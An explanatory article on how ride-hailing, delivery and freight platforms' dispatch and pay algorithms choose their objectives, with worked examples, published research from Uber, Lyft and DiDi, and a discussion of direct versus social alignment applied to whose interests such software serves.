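# Whose objectives should platform matching algorithms optimize when they set worker pay?

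## What platforms optimize and who is affected

Ride-hailing, delivery and freight platforms use apps to connect customers with drivers, couriers and truckers. These workers usually bring their own vehicles and choose when to log in, and countries differ on whether the law treats them as employees, self-employed or something in between. The platform's software chooses which worker gets each offer, as a radio dispatcher did at older taxi firms. Increasingly, it also calculates the pay for each job, whereas those firms used a fixed tariff. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of app-based work in India, describes algorithms that both allocate tasks and set wages.

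Small changes in these calculations move a lot of money. Uber completed 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. A change of fifty cents per trip would have shifted about $2 billion among the company, its workers and its customers that quarter, compared with Uber's adjusted operating income of $2.3 billion.

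### One ride from request to payout

When a customer enters an address in the app, the software first sets a price. Uber says it bases the price on the estimated time and distance, the usual demand for that route at that hour, and any tolls, taxes and fees. Surge pricing raises the price where demand exceeds supply. Suppose the customer sees $20 and accepts.

The next step is dispatch, which automatically decides which worker is offered which job. In its early days, Uber gave each customer the closest free driver. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* explains that the system now waits a few seconds, gathers nearby requests and drivers into a batch, and pairs them to reduce the average wait. In the company's example, one customer waits 2 minutes and another 9 under the old method, while each waits 4 minutes with batching, which reduces the total wait from 11 minutes to 8.

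An algorithm's objective function is the quantity it is built to maximize or minimize. Here it is the total waiting time, so the algorithm chooses the pairing that totals 8 minutes over the one that totals 11. The customer who would have waited 2 minutes now waits 4, but only the total affects the choice. A constraint is a condition that every solution must meet, whatever its effect on the objective. A limit of 8 minutes per customer would rule out the first pairing because of its 9-minute wait, even if its total were lower.

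The software then makes the driver an offer. Under upfront pay, the driver sees a fixed sum before deciding. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists inputs including trip length, surge, traffic, past earnings in the area and the chance of finding another trip quickly at the destination. The page does not give their weights, and Uber says elsewhere that it may test pricing in ways its public descriptions leave out.

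Suppose the customer pays $20 and the platform offers the driver $14. The platform keeps $6, so its take rate, the share of the customer's payment that it keeps, is 30 percent. The $6 is not all profit, because the platform has to pay for operations, support and promotions. Whether the driver accepts depends on their reservation pay, the lowest sum for which a worker will accept a particular job. If the driver's reservation pay for this trip is $11, they will accept $14, which is $3 more than their minimum, but reject $10.

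The driver accepts the offer, takes 4 minutes to reach the customer, and spends 14 minutes on the trip. Those 18 minutes, from acceptance to completion, are engaged time. Before the offer arrived, the driver had been logged in and available for 12 minutes without a job, which is waiting time. The utilization rate is engaged time divided by engaged plus waiting time, which here is 18 out of 30 minutes, or 60 percent. The $14 comes to about $47 per engaged hour, or $28 per hour logged in, before fuel and other costs. Both figures are correct, and many disputes about platform pay start when someone cites only one of them.

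Workers may also receive a bonus. *Driving growth in multi-sided markets* (Ganchi and Anvari, 2018), a presentation from inside Uber, lists guaranteed surge and "Do X, Get Y" offers among the company's tools for increasing driver hours. According to the presentation, Uber varies prices by the minute and by small hexagons on the map, incentives by the week and zip code, and sign-up guarantees by the month and city.

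Delivery also involves a restaurant or shop. The customer chooses where to order from, which determines where the courier must go and how long they may have to wait there. In freight, the customer is a shipper, a business with goods to send. A load may take days to deliver, and the trucker often chooses from a list of loads or bids for one, instead of having to respond to a single offer before time runs out.

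### The same request under different objectives

Researchers who model these systems have to state an objective, so their papers show some of the options. *Mix and Match* (2019) gives revenue and throughput (the number of requests served) as typical goals, pursued under constraints. In *On-Trip Matching and Pricing for Shared Rides* (2026), the platform maximizes its long-run average profit. *Two-stage Stochastic Matching and Pricing with Applications to Ride Hailing* (2022) uses the sum of driver efficiency and the value customers get from their rides, and says that the choice of objective "requires some care". None of these quantities measures what workers take home. *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing* (2022) does consider workers, aiming for an outcome in which two drivers who start at the same place and time have no reason to envy each other's trips. These are academic models, and companies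 do not publish the full objectives they use.

An invented example shows how much the choice of objective matters. One customer has agreed to pay $20, and three drivers are free.

| Driver | Minutes from the customer | Reservation pay | Waiting time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | $13 | 5 minutes |
| Ben | 5 | $10 | 10 minutes |
| Carla | 6 | $12 | 40 minutes |

An algorithm that minimizes the customer's wait picks Ana. One that maximizes the platform's margin, and can estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept, picks Ben, leaving the platform $10. One that evens out unpaid waiting picks Carla. All three algorithms could be working correctly. A constraint can also change the outcome without changing the objective. If no job may pay less than $12, Ben no longer costs less than Carla, and the platform keeps $8 with either.

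### What each party wants from the match

The platform and its shareholders want completed trips, growth and a margin on each trip. Lower pay widens the margin until too few workers log in, so the company has an interest in keeping workers content, but only as far as needed to retain enough of them. Uber describes its goal more broadly, as a marketplace "where everyone can thrive", with dependable and flexible earnings for drivers and reliable and affordable rides for customers.

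Workers want good, predictable pay for all the time they put in. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, presents 11 workers' accounts of pay that an algorithm computes job by job. They complain of income they cannot plan around, offers they have seconds to judge, and long days. One London driver describes going from 10 hours a day to 12 to earn enough. *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) adds to these interests protection from injury and from arbitrary removal from the app, and a right to understand and challenge automated decisions. Workers also compete with one another. An interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* reports frequent complaints that new recruits get more orders and better pay than experienced workers. A rule that favored experienced workers would lead new recruits to complain instead.

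Customers want a short wait and a low price. They too can lose from the way a platform calculates prices. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft gave different people very different prices for identical trips. Customers' safety also depends on whether the driver has had enough sleep.

Restaurants want the app to show them to enough people, and they want a courier to arrive when the food is ready. Shippers want a truck that arrives on time at a rate they can budget for.

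The city government and everyone else on the streets take no part in the transaction but still live with the traffic, parking and accidents. Simet and Bacciarelli recount that workers' protests in India pushed the government to restrict promises of delivery within 10 minutes because they put dangerous pressure on couriers, though customers presumably liked the speed.

### Where the interests collide

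Short waits for customers depend on idle workers. When free drivers are spread across a neighborhood, one is always close. Ganchi and Anvari divide a driver's hour into idle time, time en route and time on the trip. They label idle time "not earning" and observe that it reduces customers' waits on Uber's standard service. Most platforms pay workers nothing for this time. Sharp cites research in which British couriers and drivers reported waiting an average of ten hours a week for jobs.

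If 100 drivers are logged in and 60 have a job at any moment, utilization is 60 percent. If 20 more log in and the number of requests stays the same, utilization falls to 50 percent and average pay per logged-in hour falls by a sixth. Customers wait less. The total amount the platform pays drivers hardly changes. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) makes this last point about Uber in Britain, where the company pays only for the drive to the customer and the trip.

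Uber argues that requests do not stay the same. In Ganchi and Anvari's growth cycle, more driver hours shorten waits, shorter waits bring more requests, and more requests create more earning opportunities. In the example, 12 more jobs in progress at any moment would restore the old utilization rate. Customers' response will vary by city and by hour, and a diagram cannot show whether it would be that strong. Some interests do overlap, since a pairing that shortens the trip to the pickup helps both sides. Workers also would not gain from a utilization rate of 100 percent, because with nobody free each new customer would face a long wait, and many would give up.

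A second conflict is over workers' freedom to decline trips. Drivers take 10 seconds on average to decide to decline a trip, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*. If the first 12 drivers in an airport queue turn down an unprofitable ride, the customer has already waited two minutes, and many customers cancel at that point. A platform can respond by paying more for such rides. It can also make refusal harder by shortening the time to answer, hiding the destination or sending fewer offers to drivers who refuse often. One Uber driver in Sharp's report has six seconds to answer and believes that the algorithm withholds work from those who reject too much. His testimony is good evidence of what the countdown feels like to a driver, but it cannot show how the dispatch software treats refusals.

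### Two ways to be misaligned

Researchers in AI alignment study how to make an AI system pursue the goals that people intend, but this description doesn't specify which people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate two questions that it tends to blur. Direct alignment concerns whether a system pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on others. Social alignment concerns whether the system's goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

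Dispatch software can fail to meet the platform's objective, or it can meet the objective in a way that harms drivers. Suppose a platform wants short waits for riders, but its software sends the driver who is nearest in a straight line, even though that driver is across a river and 12 minutes away by road. The company's engineers will fix this by using travel times. Now suppose the software shortens waits as the company asked, but does so by keeping a large pool of unpaid drivers on hand. The engineers have no bug to fix because the objective leaves out the drivers' time, and better engineering would only pursue the same objective more efficiently.

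The same outcome can result from either kind of failure. Korinek and Balwit give two versions of an example in which a developer's system maximizes engagement on a social network and increases political polarization. In one version, the developer is dismayed, so the system has failed its operator. In the other, he learns of the polarization and carries on, so the failure is social. A fall in drivers' hourly pay could likewise be either kind of failure. A company has a strong incentive to fix a system that fails the company itself, but correcting a social failure usually takes outside pressure through law, bargaining or competition.

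Korinek and Balwit center social alignment on externalities, which are effects on others who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. A platform can fairly reply that a driver who sees the pay and destination before accepting a job has agreed to it. This reply is much stronger for engaged time than for waiting time, because each additional driver who logs in lengthens the wait of other drivers, who had no say and are not compensated. Social alignment requires someone to weigh this added waiting against the benefits, but not to eliminate it, and a city might reasonably decide that quick and cheap rides are worth a good deal of idle time.

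Researchers faced this problem earlier with recommender systems, the software that ranks songs, products or news for each user. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, point out that most real recommenders must trade off the interests of users, producers and the operator, and that they can also harm people outside the system, as when driving directions send traffic through a quiet neighborhood. Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), in *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness*, use Uber Eats as their example. They call couriers "side stakeholders" because the app's restaurant suggestions affect their workload and the distance they travel, though couriers neither receive the suggestions nor appear in them. Abdollahpouri and Burke argue that Uber Eats must take couriers' preferences into account because it cannot survive without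 them. But a platform only needs enough couriers, and where many people are waiting to log in, it can replace the unhappy ones who leave.

Later papers extend the argument from the software to the company that owns it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a system perfectly aligned with its operating organization can still do harm if that organization's goals clash with other people's. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists the question of who should settle the trade-offs among the field's open problems. Auditors can measure a system's effects before that question is answered. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) note that an auditor can assess how a system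 treats each group without feeding the results back into the algorithm. For a ride-hailing platform, that would mean reporting drivers' pay per logged-in hour next to customers' average wait, whichever of the two the software optimizes.

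## How dispatch assigns jobs to workers

Like Uber, its American rival Lyft and the Chinese platform DiDi assign jobs in batches. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains what Lyft does with each batch. The software filters out pairs of requests and drivers that could not work well, for example because the driver is too far away or has the wrong type of car. It then scores each remaining pair, chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score, and sends the offers. If a driver declines an offer or lets it time out, the request goes into a later batch.

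Longer batches allow better pairings, because the best driver for one customer may be the only driver near another customer who appears a minute later. But customers then wait longer to find out who is coming, and some will look for another way to travel. Lyft and DiDi both use batches of a few seconds.

### The assignment problem

Number the jobs i and the workers j. Let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if dispatch gives job i to worker j, and 0 if it does not. Let wᵢⱼ be the score of that pair. The software has to solve this problem:

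maximize Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs, subject to

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every job i (at most one worker per job)
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every worker j (at most one job per worker)

With 20 jobs and 20 workers, there are more than two billion billion ways to pair them. The software doesn't have to try them all, because the Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing quickly even for large batches.

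The company chooses how to score each possible match between a driver and a job. Qin, Tang and colleagues explain in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* that DiDi's basic method used the negative of the pickup distance, so a closer driver scored higher. A company that wants revenue could score by price instead, but when requests outnumber drivers, this would send drivers to the most expensive trips, however distant, and leave customers who wanted short trips unserved batch after batch.

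Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) write in *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* that Lyft's scores depend on predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay, driver utilization and other features of the ride, but they do not give the weights. Azagirre and colleagues write that most improvements to Lyft's matching have come from changes to the scores and filters. A company can therefore change the objective of dispatch without changing the method that solves the matching problem.

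### Two workers and two orders

Suppose Worker A has earned £90 today and Worker B has earned £40. Order 1 pays £15 and order 2 pays £6. The pickup times are:

| | Order 1 (£15) | Order 2 (£6) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Worker B | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

If each match's score were the negative of its pickup time, dispatch could get the highest total, zero, by assigning nobody. A fixed bonus for each match solves this. If each match scores 10 minus the pickup time in minutes, giving order 1 to worker A and order 2 to worker B scores 8 + 6 = 14. The reverse scores 7 + 4 = 11, so dispatch picks the first assignment.

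| Pairing | Total pickup time | A's earnings afterwards | B's earnings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes order 1, B takes order 2 | 6 minutes | £105 | £46 |
| A takes order 2, B takes order 1 | 9 minutes | £96 | £55 |

A rule that maximized the lowest earnings would choose the second pairing, which leaves B with £55 instead of £46. That pairing adds three minutes of driving to pickups. The first customer waits 6 minutes instead of 2, and the second waits 3 instead of 4.

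The workers receive £21 in total either way, so an algorithm that maximized total worker income on these two orders would score both pairings equally. The day's earnings do not affect the assignment because they are not in the score. If A had earned £40 and B £90, dispatch would still give A the £15 order. B's low earnings would affect the assignment only if the company added them to the score as a fairness term or wrote a constraint based on them.

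### How dispatch looks ahead

Each match also moves a driver across the city, which affects the matches that are possible later. A driver who finishes a trip in an empty suburb may have a long wait or a long drive back. DiDi and Lyft account for this with a value function, V(s), which estimates how much an average driver will earn from a given place and time onward. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers who log in at 7 am in Oakland. One goes on to earn $300 and the other $150, so the value of being there at that time is the average, $225.

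Lyft scores a trip by how much it would add to the driver's expected earnings:

score = r + (1 − p)(γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected immediate reward from the trip, p is the chance of a cancellation, s is the driver's current place and time, and s′ is where and when the trip would end. The discount factor γ is below 1, so raising it to the power of the trip's duration d makes later earnings count for less.

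In an invented example without cancellations or discounting, a driver is in an area with a value of $60. A $20 trip to a quiet suburb, where the value is $35, scores 20 + 35 − 60 = −5. A $12 trip downtown, where the value is $55, scores 12 + 55 − 60 = 7, so dispatch picks the $12 trip. If only the suburban trip were available, leaving the driver free would give a higher total score than assigning it.

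The software learns these values from what happens to drivers. After each match, it moves its old estimate part of the way toward the new evidence:

new V(s) = V(s) + α(r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

In the example, the downtown trip is worth $12 + $55 = $67, which is $7 above the old estimate. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate rises from $60 to $60.70. Lyft's software treats every four seconds a driver spends without a job as a trip that pays nothing, which lowers the estimate slightly.

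DiDi's first version divided each city into hexagons and the day into slots of a few minutes, and learned a value for each combination of hexagon and slot from, for example, a month of past trips. Maps from a later version for one large Chinese city show high values in the suburbs before the morning rush, when many people want a ride to the center, and in the center before the evening rush.

When there are more drivers than requests, subtracting V(s) favors drivers whose current location has poor prospects, a side effect that Qin and colleagues count as an improvement in fairness. This helps to even out differences between places but not between individuals, since V describes a typical driver. If Workers A and B were parked on the same street in the same type of car, they would have the same V, regardless of what each had earned or how long each had waited.

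### What DiDi and Lyft gained from it

DiDi originally broadcast each request to every available driver within a set radius, and the first to accept got the job. It then began matching requests to drivers in batches, scoring possible matches by pickup distance. In 2017 its researchers began working on reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions using feedback on their results. Xu and colleagues published the first version in *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2018).

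The main objective was to maximize the total income of all drivers over a day, with short pickups as a second aim. Each driver received a fixed percentage of the fare, so maximizing total driver income also maximized total fares and DiDi's commission. The objective did not include how that income was divided among drivers or how many hours they had to be logged in to earn it.

DiDi tested its old and new dispatch algorithms in alternating three-hour blocks, reversing their order on alternate days. It could not split users between the two because both algorithms would have drawn on the same drivers. After these tests, DiDi adopted the 2018 system in more than 20 large Chinese cities. It tested a successor, which used a neural network to estimate the values, in several other cities. There, the successor improved total driver income, the share of requests assigned and the share completed by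 0.5 to 2 percent over the existing system.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports on a later DiDi system, which raised total driver income by more than 1.3 percent in tests. After DiDi fully launched it in one of its main international markets, a statistical analysis found improvements of up to 5.3 percent in major performance measures. The 1.3 percent figure is more reliable because it comes from testing the system directly against another algorithm.

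Lyft began its own project in early 2020 and launched the resulting algorithm everywhere in late 2021. Its software updates the values in real time, whereas DiDi's systems then learned from stored data and kept the same values for days or weeks. Lyft tested the algorithm by switching it on and off across all its markets for about a month. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each block had to last more than four hours, and the researchers discarded the data from around each switch.

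The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent. Customer cancellations fell by 3 percent, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1 percent. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

Azagirre and colleagues write that the change also benefited drivers by creating more opportunities to earn. This is plausible, since drivers as a group served more customers. But the table of results has no measure of driver earnings, per hour or otherwise, even though the algorithm's designers describe it as maximizing them. The paper is also inconsistent about the algorithm's reward, which one passage defines as the driver's earnings from the trip and others define as the fare. If drivers get a fixed share of every fare, the difference hardly matters, because both definitions rank trips in the same order. If the platform sets pay separately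 from the fare, an algorithm that maximizes fares could favor high-fare trips that pay the driver little.

### What the companies have published since

DiDi has continued to use learned systems for more of the dispatch process. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to dispatch drivers within a local area, with a single model replacing the separate steps of predicting people's behavior and solving the assignment problem.

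In *EXHOLD*, Liu, Wan and Lu (2026) describe a more recent DiDi system that sorts possible pairs of drivers and requests into tiers and delays the weaker ones in case a better match appears. The researchers are unusually open about what the system rewards. A completed trip earns one point, and cancellations lose points. A customer's cancellation loses more points than a driver's. The researchers explain that this is because customers' bad experiences are harder to model from past data. Smaller terms cover the estimated pickup time and how long the customer has been waiting, but no term covers how long the driver has been waiting.

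DiDi tested the system for 21 days in five Brazilian cities, from December 2025 to January 2026, alternating it with the old one every 30 minutes. The trip completion rate rose by 0.49 percent and driver income by 0.50 percent, while customer cancellations fell by about 2 percent. Driver cancellations fell by 0.92 percent, but that drop could have been due to chance. DiDi now uses the system throughout Brazil.

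The researchers also tried a version that penalized drivers' cancellations more heavily than customers'. It raised driver income by 0.43 percent, slightly less than the version that put customers first. The difference is small, but it suggests that drivers do not automatically gain when a company gives their side of the transaction more weight. All these figures measure only income. Liu and colleagues report how long customers wait for a driver to accept, but not how long drivers wait for an offer.

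Lyft's standard system offers each request to one driver at a time, so each time a driver declines, the customer waits several more seconds. To reduce this delay, Lyft is moving toward offering the same request to several drivers at once. This resembles the broadcasts that DiDi gave up, except that Lyft's software chooses a small group of drivers for each request.

Choosing the groups is much harder than choosing pairs. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with only two customers and equal scores for every pair, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The paper therefore gives faster methods that guarantee at least 63 percent of the best possible total.

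In the second paper, Ekbatani and colleagues used Lyft data to simulate 25 minutes of a weekday afternoon in an American city. When the software offered a ride to one driver at a time, the average match took about 43 seconds. When it could notify up to three drivers and gave the ride to the first who accepted, the average match took about 39 seconds, and more customers got a ride. Waiting for all the notified drivers to respond and then picking the best one produced better matches but took longer.

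The drawback for drivers is that they can accept a job and then lose it to someone else, and they cannot receive other offers while one is pending. The simulation assumes that drivers still accept offers as often as before. Ekbatani and colleagues tested that assumption and found that most of the advantage disappears if acceptance rates fall by about 40 percent. They also had no scores for pairs of drivers and customers who never overlapped in reality, so they scored every pair by distance alone, which makes the simulation less informative about pay than Lyft's real scores would be.

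### Why waiting time drops out

A platform's profit over an evening can be written as:

profit = Σ (customer's payment − worker's pay − other costs of the trip) − c × H

The sum covers all completed trips, H is the total hours workers spend waiting, and c is what the platform pays for each of those hours. If the platform pays only for engaged time, c is zero, so the last term is zero however long workers wait.

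Adding another idle worker never lowers the best possible matching score. Dispatch can leave the new worker unassigned and keep the pairing it would have chosen anyway, so it gives that worker a job only if doing so raises the total.

Suppose Worker C joins A and B, and is 1 minute from order 1 and 5 minutes from order 2. The best pairing now gives order 1 to C and order 2 to A, which cuts the total pickup time from 6 minutes to 4 and leaves customers better off. B gets no order and stays at £40. The platform still pays £21 in total, but three workers now share it instead of two, so average pay falls from £10.50 to £7.

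Paying for waiting time would not change the choice within this batch, because with three workers and two orders, one worker goes without a job either way. It would change whether the platform wants C to be logged in. When waiting is unpaid, the platform gains from any improvement in pickup times, however small. At £12 an hour, a worker who waits 15 minutes between jobs would cost the platform £3 per job, and it would have to decide whether slightly faster pickups were worth that much.

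The improvements get smaller as drivers are added. If free drivers are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so it takes four times as many drivers to halve the distance and sixteen times as many to cut it to a quarter. A platform that paid drivers for waiting would stop adding them at some point, but when waiting is unpaid, nothing in the matching score gives the platform a reason to stop.

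DiDi's objective does count waiting indirectly. Qin and colleagues point out that if the number of drivers and their hours are fixed, more time on trips means less time driving to pickups or sitting idle. Good dispatch therefore benefits drivers who are already logged in. But the number of drivers changes over weeks and months. If 20 more drivers join 100, as in the earlier example, faster pickups might keep a few more customers and raise total driver income by 2 percent. The system would have improved by that measure, although average hourly earnings would have fallen by 15 percent.

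Lyft's value function has the same gap. It assigns an idle driver a reward of zero, even though the driver uses up time and fuel. A platform could use a negative number instead. *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing*, the academic model that is also designed to prevent envy between drivers, subtracts drivers' costs from the total it maximizes, so driving without a customer lowers that total even though no customer is affected.

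### Do workers who wait too long leave?

A platform could answer that making workers wait always harms the platform too, since workers who wait too long will log off or quit. Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *LLM-ODDR*, an academic study that tested dispatch by a large language model on taxi data from Manhattan. They warn that maximizing immediate revenue can reduce driver utilization, which leads to dissatisfied drivers and eventually to a shortage. They give this as a reason for their design but do not measure the effect.

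Platforms have reason to avoid a shortage of drivers. When few drivers are free, the nearest one may be far away. Long pickups then take up drivers' time, leaving even fewer free. Economists call this cycle a wild goose chase, and Azagirre and colleagues list it among the problems that Lyft's dispatch has to avoid.

Their account of the pandemic also gives some evidence about how drivers respond to changes in demand. When demand collapsed in early 2020, drivers who depended on the income tended to stay for the first few weeks. The number of drivers then fell gradually to match the lower demand, and when customers came back, drivers did not always return at the same pace. So workers leave when there is too little work, but slowly, and replacing them can take time. The pandemic is a poor guide to ordinary conditions, though, because drivers also had to consider the risk of infection and could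 receive stimulus payments.

In Ekbatani and colleagues' Lyft simulation, an idle driver leaves with a probability of 0.001 in every three-second cycle, and an unmatched customer leaves with a probability of 0.01. At these rates, 18 percent of idle drivers would leave within ten minutes, and the same share of unmatched customers would leave within one. These probabilities are assumptions, whereas the simulation's acceptance rates are calibrated to Lyft's data. The chance of leaving also stays constant, so a driver who has waited for 40 minutes is no more likely to give up than one who has just logged in, even though the argument depends on drivers becoming more likely to leave the longer they wait.

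The companies' own experiments are badly suited to filling this gap. DiDi switched algorithms every three hours in its early tests and every 30 minutes in Brazil, and Lyft used blocks of a few hours, so the same drivers worked under both algorithms. If the new one made waiting so much worse that some drivers quit after a month, they would disappear from both sides of the comparison, and the test would show no difference. To detect the effect, a company would have to run each algorithm in separate cities for months and track how many drivers remained.

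Even if workers do leave, the platform pays only to replace them. Suppose it costs $300 to recruit a new driver, and ten extra hours of waiting a week cause one driver in 50 to quit that week. The expected cost to the platform is $6 per driver, or 60 cents for each hour of waiting. That gives the platform some reason to limit waiting, but 60 cents is far less than most drivers would say an hour of their time is worth.

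## Setting the customer's price and the driver's pay separately

Dispatch determines who gets a job, but a driver's income also depends on how the platform calculates the pay. Uber drivers used to be able to check this calculation because Uber charged customers by distance and time, kept a fixed percentage, and passed on the rest. One London driver told Sharp that he could put the miles and minutes into a spreadsheet and know exactly what he would get. Uber now sets the customer's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so the percentage it keeps can vary from trip to trip.

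### From a fixed commission to upfront pay

In Britain, Uber's commission started at 20 percent and later rose to 25 percent. Ocampo (2025), in *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Predatory ‘Take Rates’*, reports that the American commission rose from as little as 10 percent in early promotions to 20 percent, and then to 25 percent for new drivers in San Francisco in 2014. Ocampo wrote this fact sheet for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers.

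A fixed commission constrains the platform's pricing. At 25 percent, a $20 fare pays the driver $15. If Uber raises the fare to $24, the driver's pay rises to $18, and Uber gets only $1 of the extra $4. Binns and colleagues point out that this gave drivers and the company a shared interest in higher fares. Without the constraint, Uber can charge $24 and still pay $15, which raises its take rate from 25 to 37.5 percent.

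Uber removed the constraint in stages. In June 2016, it began quoting customers a fixed price before the trip in some American cities, but still paid drivers by the old formula. Fortune (2017) reported that drivers quickly noticed the mismatch, and that one in California sued Uber, alleging a scheme to defraud drivers. Uber also charged some customers less than the standard fare, particularly on shared rides, without cutting the driver's pay.

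The larger change came when Uber stopped using the formula for drivers too. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported the switch to upfront pay in several major American cities. Uber made the same switch in London in February 2023 and in the rest of Britain by that summer.

Uber defends upfront pay as a gain for drivers, and a spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that it "lets them decide what's worth their time." The old formula paid the same per mile wherever a trip ended, so a driver got nothing extra for ending up in a quiet suburb. Setting pay separately from the customer's price lets a platform compensate the driver for that. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School criticizes it because it also lets the platform offer less whenever it expects someone to accept.

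### Why a multiplier distorts drivers' choices

Surge pricing originally multiplied the customer's fare and the driver's pay by the same number, so a multiplier of 2 doubled both. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) explain in *Driver Surge Pricing* why this encourages drivers to turn down the wrong trips. Their theory informed Uber's switch from a multiplier to a flat bonus. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber as well as at a university.

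Their model follows one driver who knows the length and pay of each trip and can decline without a penalty. The driver tries to maximize average earnings over all the time spent logged in:

hourly earnings = average pay per accepted trip ÷ (average wait for an acceptable trip + average length of an accepted trip)

Garg and Nazerzadeh call a pay system "incentive compatible" if accepting every trip earns the driver the most. When demand never changes, pay in proportion to a trip's length is incentive compatible. The driver's best strategy in that case is to accept any trip that pays more per minute than some threshold, so if all trips pay the same per minute, the driver has no reason to decline any.

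In the full model, demand switches at random between normal and surge conditions, and the driver gets the rate that applied when the trip began. A driver who starts a long trip during a surge therefore keeps earning the surge rate after the surge ends, so drivers can gain by declining short trips during a surge in the hope of a long one. At normal times, drivers do better by declining long trips, which might keep them busy through the next surge.

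Suppose the normal rate is 50 cents a minute, a surge doubles it, and the surge will end in 10 minutes. The platform offers a driver a 10-minute trip. The driver can accept it and then work at the normal rate for 35 minutes without a break, or decline it, wait 5 minutes and get a 40-minute trip. Both choices take 45 minutes.

| Driver's choice | With a multiplier of 2 | With a flat bonus of $12.50 |
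|---|---|---|
| Accept the short trip, then do normal work | $10 + $17.50 = $27.50 | $17.50 + $17.50 = $35 |
| Decline it and take the long trip | $40 | $32.50 |

The two surge trips cost the platform $50 in total under either method. With the multiplier, the driver earns $12.50 more by declining the short trip, whereas the flat bonus makes accepting it worth $2.50 more.

The exact incentive-compatible formula is more complicated, but it too pays short surge trips more per minute than long ones, and a flat bonus closely approximates it. Garg and Nazerzadeh also tested the idea on data from RideAustin, a Texas ride-hailing service, and found that a bonus valued trips more accurately than a multiplier. This helps customers, who wait longer when drivers decline trips. It also helps less selective drivers, because under a multiplier they get the trips that others reject.

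A platform can pay a flat bonus only if it can set pay separately from the fare. In the example, suppose Uber still doubles customers' fares and normally keeps 25 percent of the fare. The customer then pays $13.33 for the short trip and the driver gets $17.50, so Uber loses $4.17. For the long trip, the customer pays $53.33 and the driver gets $32.50, so Uber keeps $20.83. Uber still keeps 25 percent of the two fares combined. Very high take rates on some trips therefore don't by themselves show that a platform is taking more overall.

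### Who gains from surge pricing

Garg and Nazerzadeh hold total driver pay constant, so their result doesn't show whether drivers gain from surge pricing. Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, estimated this using Uber data and a model of where customers request rides, where drivers work and how the two match. He compared surge pricing with a uniform price that Uber would choose.

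For every $100 of gross revenue, surge pricing leaves customers $3.57 better off, while drivers lose 98 cents and Uber loses 50 cents of current profit. Customers at all income levels benefit. Drivers who work long hours, especially women, lose the most.

Drivers lose from surge pricing even though it raises pay at busy times. This is probably because Uber would otherwise have to set a uniform price high enough to prevent shortages on a Friday night, and drivers would earn that price on a quiet Tuesday too. Surge pricing could still benefit someone who drives only during surges, though it hurts those who drive all day.

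An earlier version of the study, in *Essays on the economics of ride hailing*, used data from Houston and found the same pattern with larger effects. Customers gained $6.97, while drivers lost $1.97 and Uber lost $1.42. The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In both versions, customers gain more than enough to compensate drivers, but surge pricing includes no such payment. An algorithm that maximized the combined welfare of all three groups would still choose surge pricing.

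### How market power lowers pay

Once a platform can set pay freely, competition for drivers limits how low it can go. Economists have a standard formula for an employer with market power, meaning one that can cut pay without losing all its workers. To attract one more hour of work, this employer has to raise pay slightly for everyone, so the additional hour costs it more than the hourly wage. It stops adding hours when that full cost equals the revenue that the last hour brings in:

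w × (1 + 1/ε) = MRP, which gives w = MRP × ε/(1 + ε)

Here w is hourly pay, and MRP, the marginal revenue product, is the revenue from one more hour of work. The elasticity of labor supply, ε, is the percentage by which workers' hours rise when the employer raises pay by 1 percent. If another hour of driving brings in $40 and ε is 3, the most profitable pay is $40 × 3/4 = $30. The $10 difference, called the markdown, shrinks as ε rises, because workers who can easily go elsewhere will leave if pay falls.

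Nobody outside the companies can look up ε for Uber drivers. Senator Mike Lee (2026), who chairs the US Senate's antitrust subcommittee, cites an estimate that Uber received about 76 percent of American ride-hailing spending in March 2024 and Lyft 24 percent. These figures suggest market power, but they measure where customers spend rather than where drivers could work. Many drivers use both apps, and some could take other jobs. The formula also assumes that all drivers get the same pay, so it doesn't cover the claim that platforms tailor pay to each driver.

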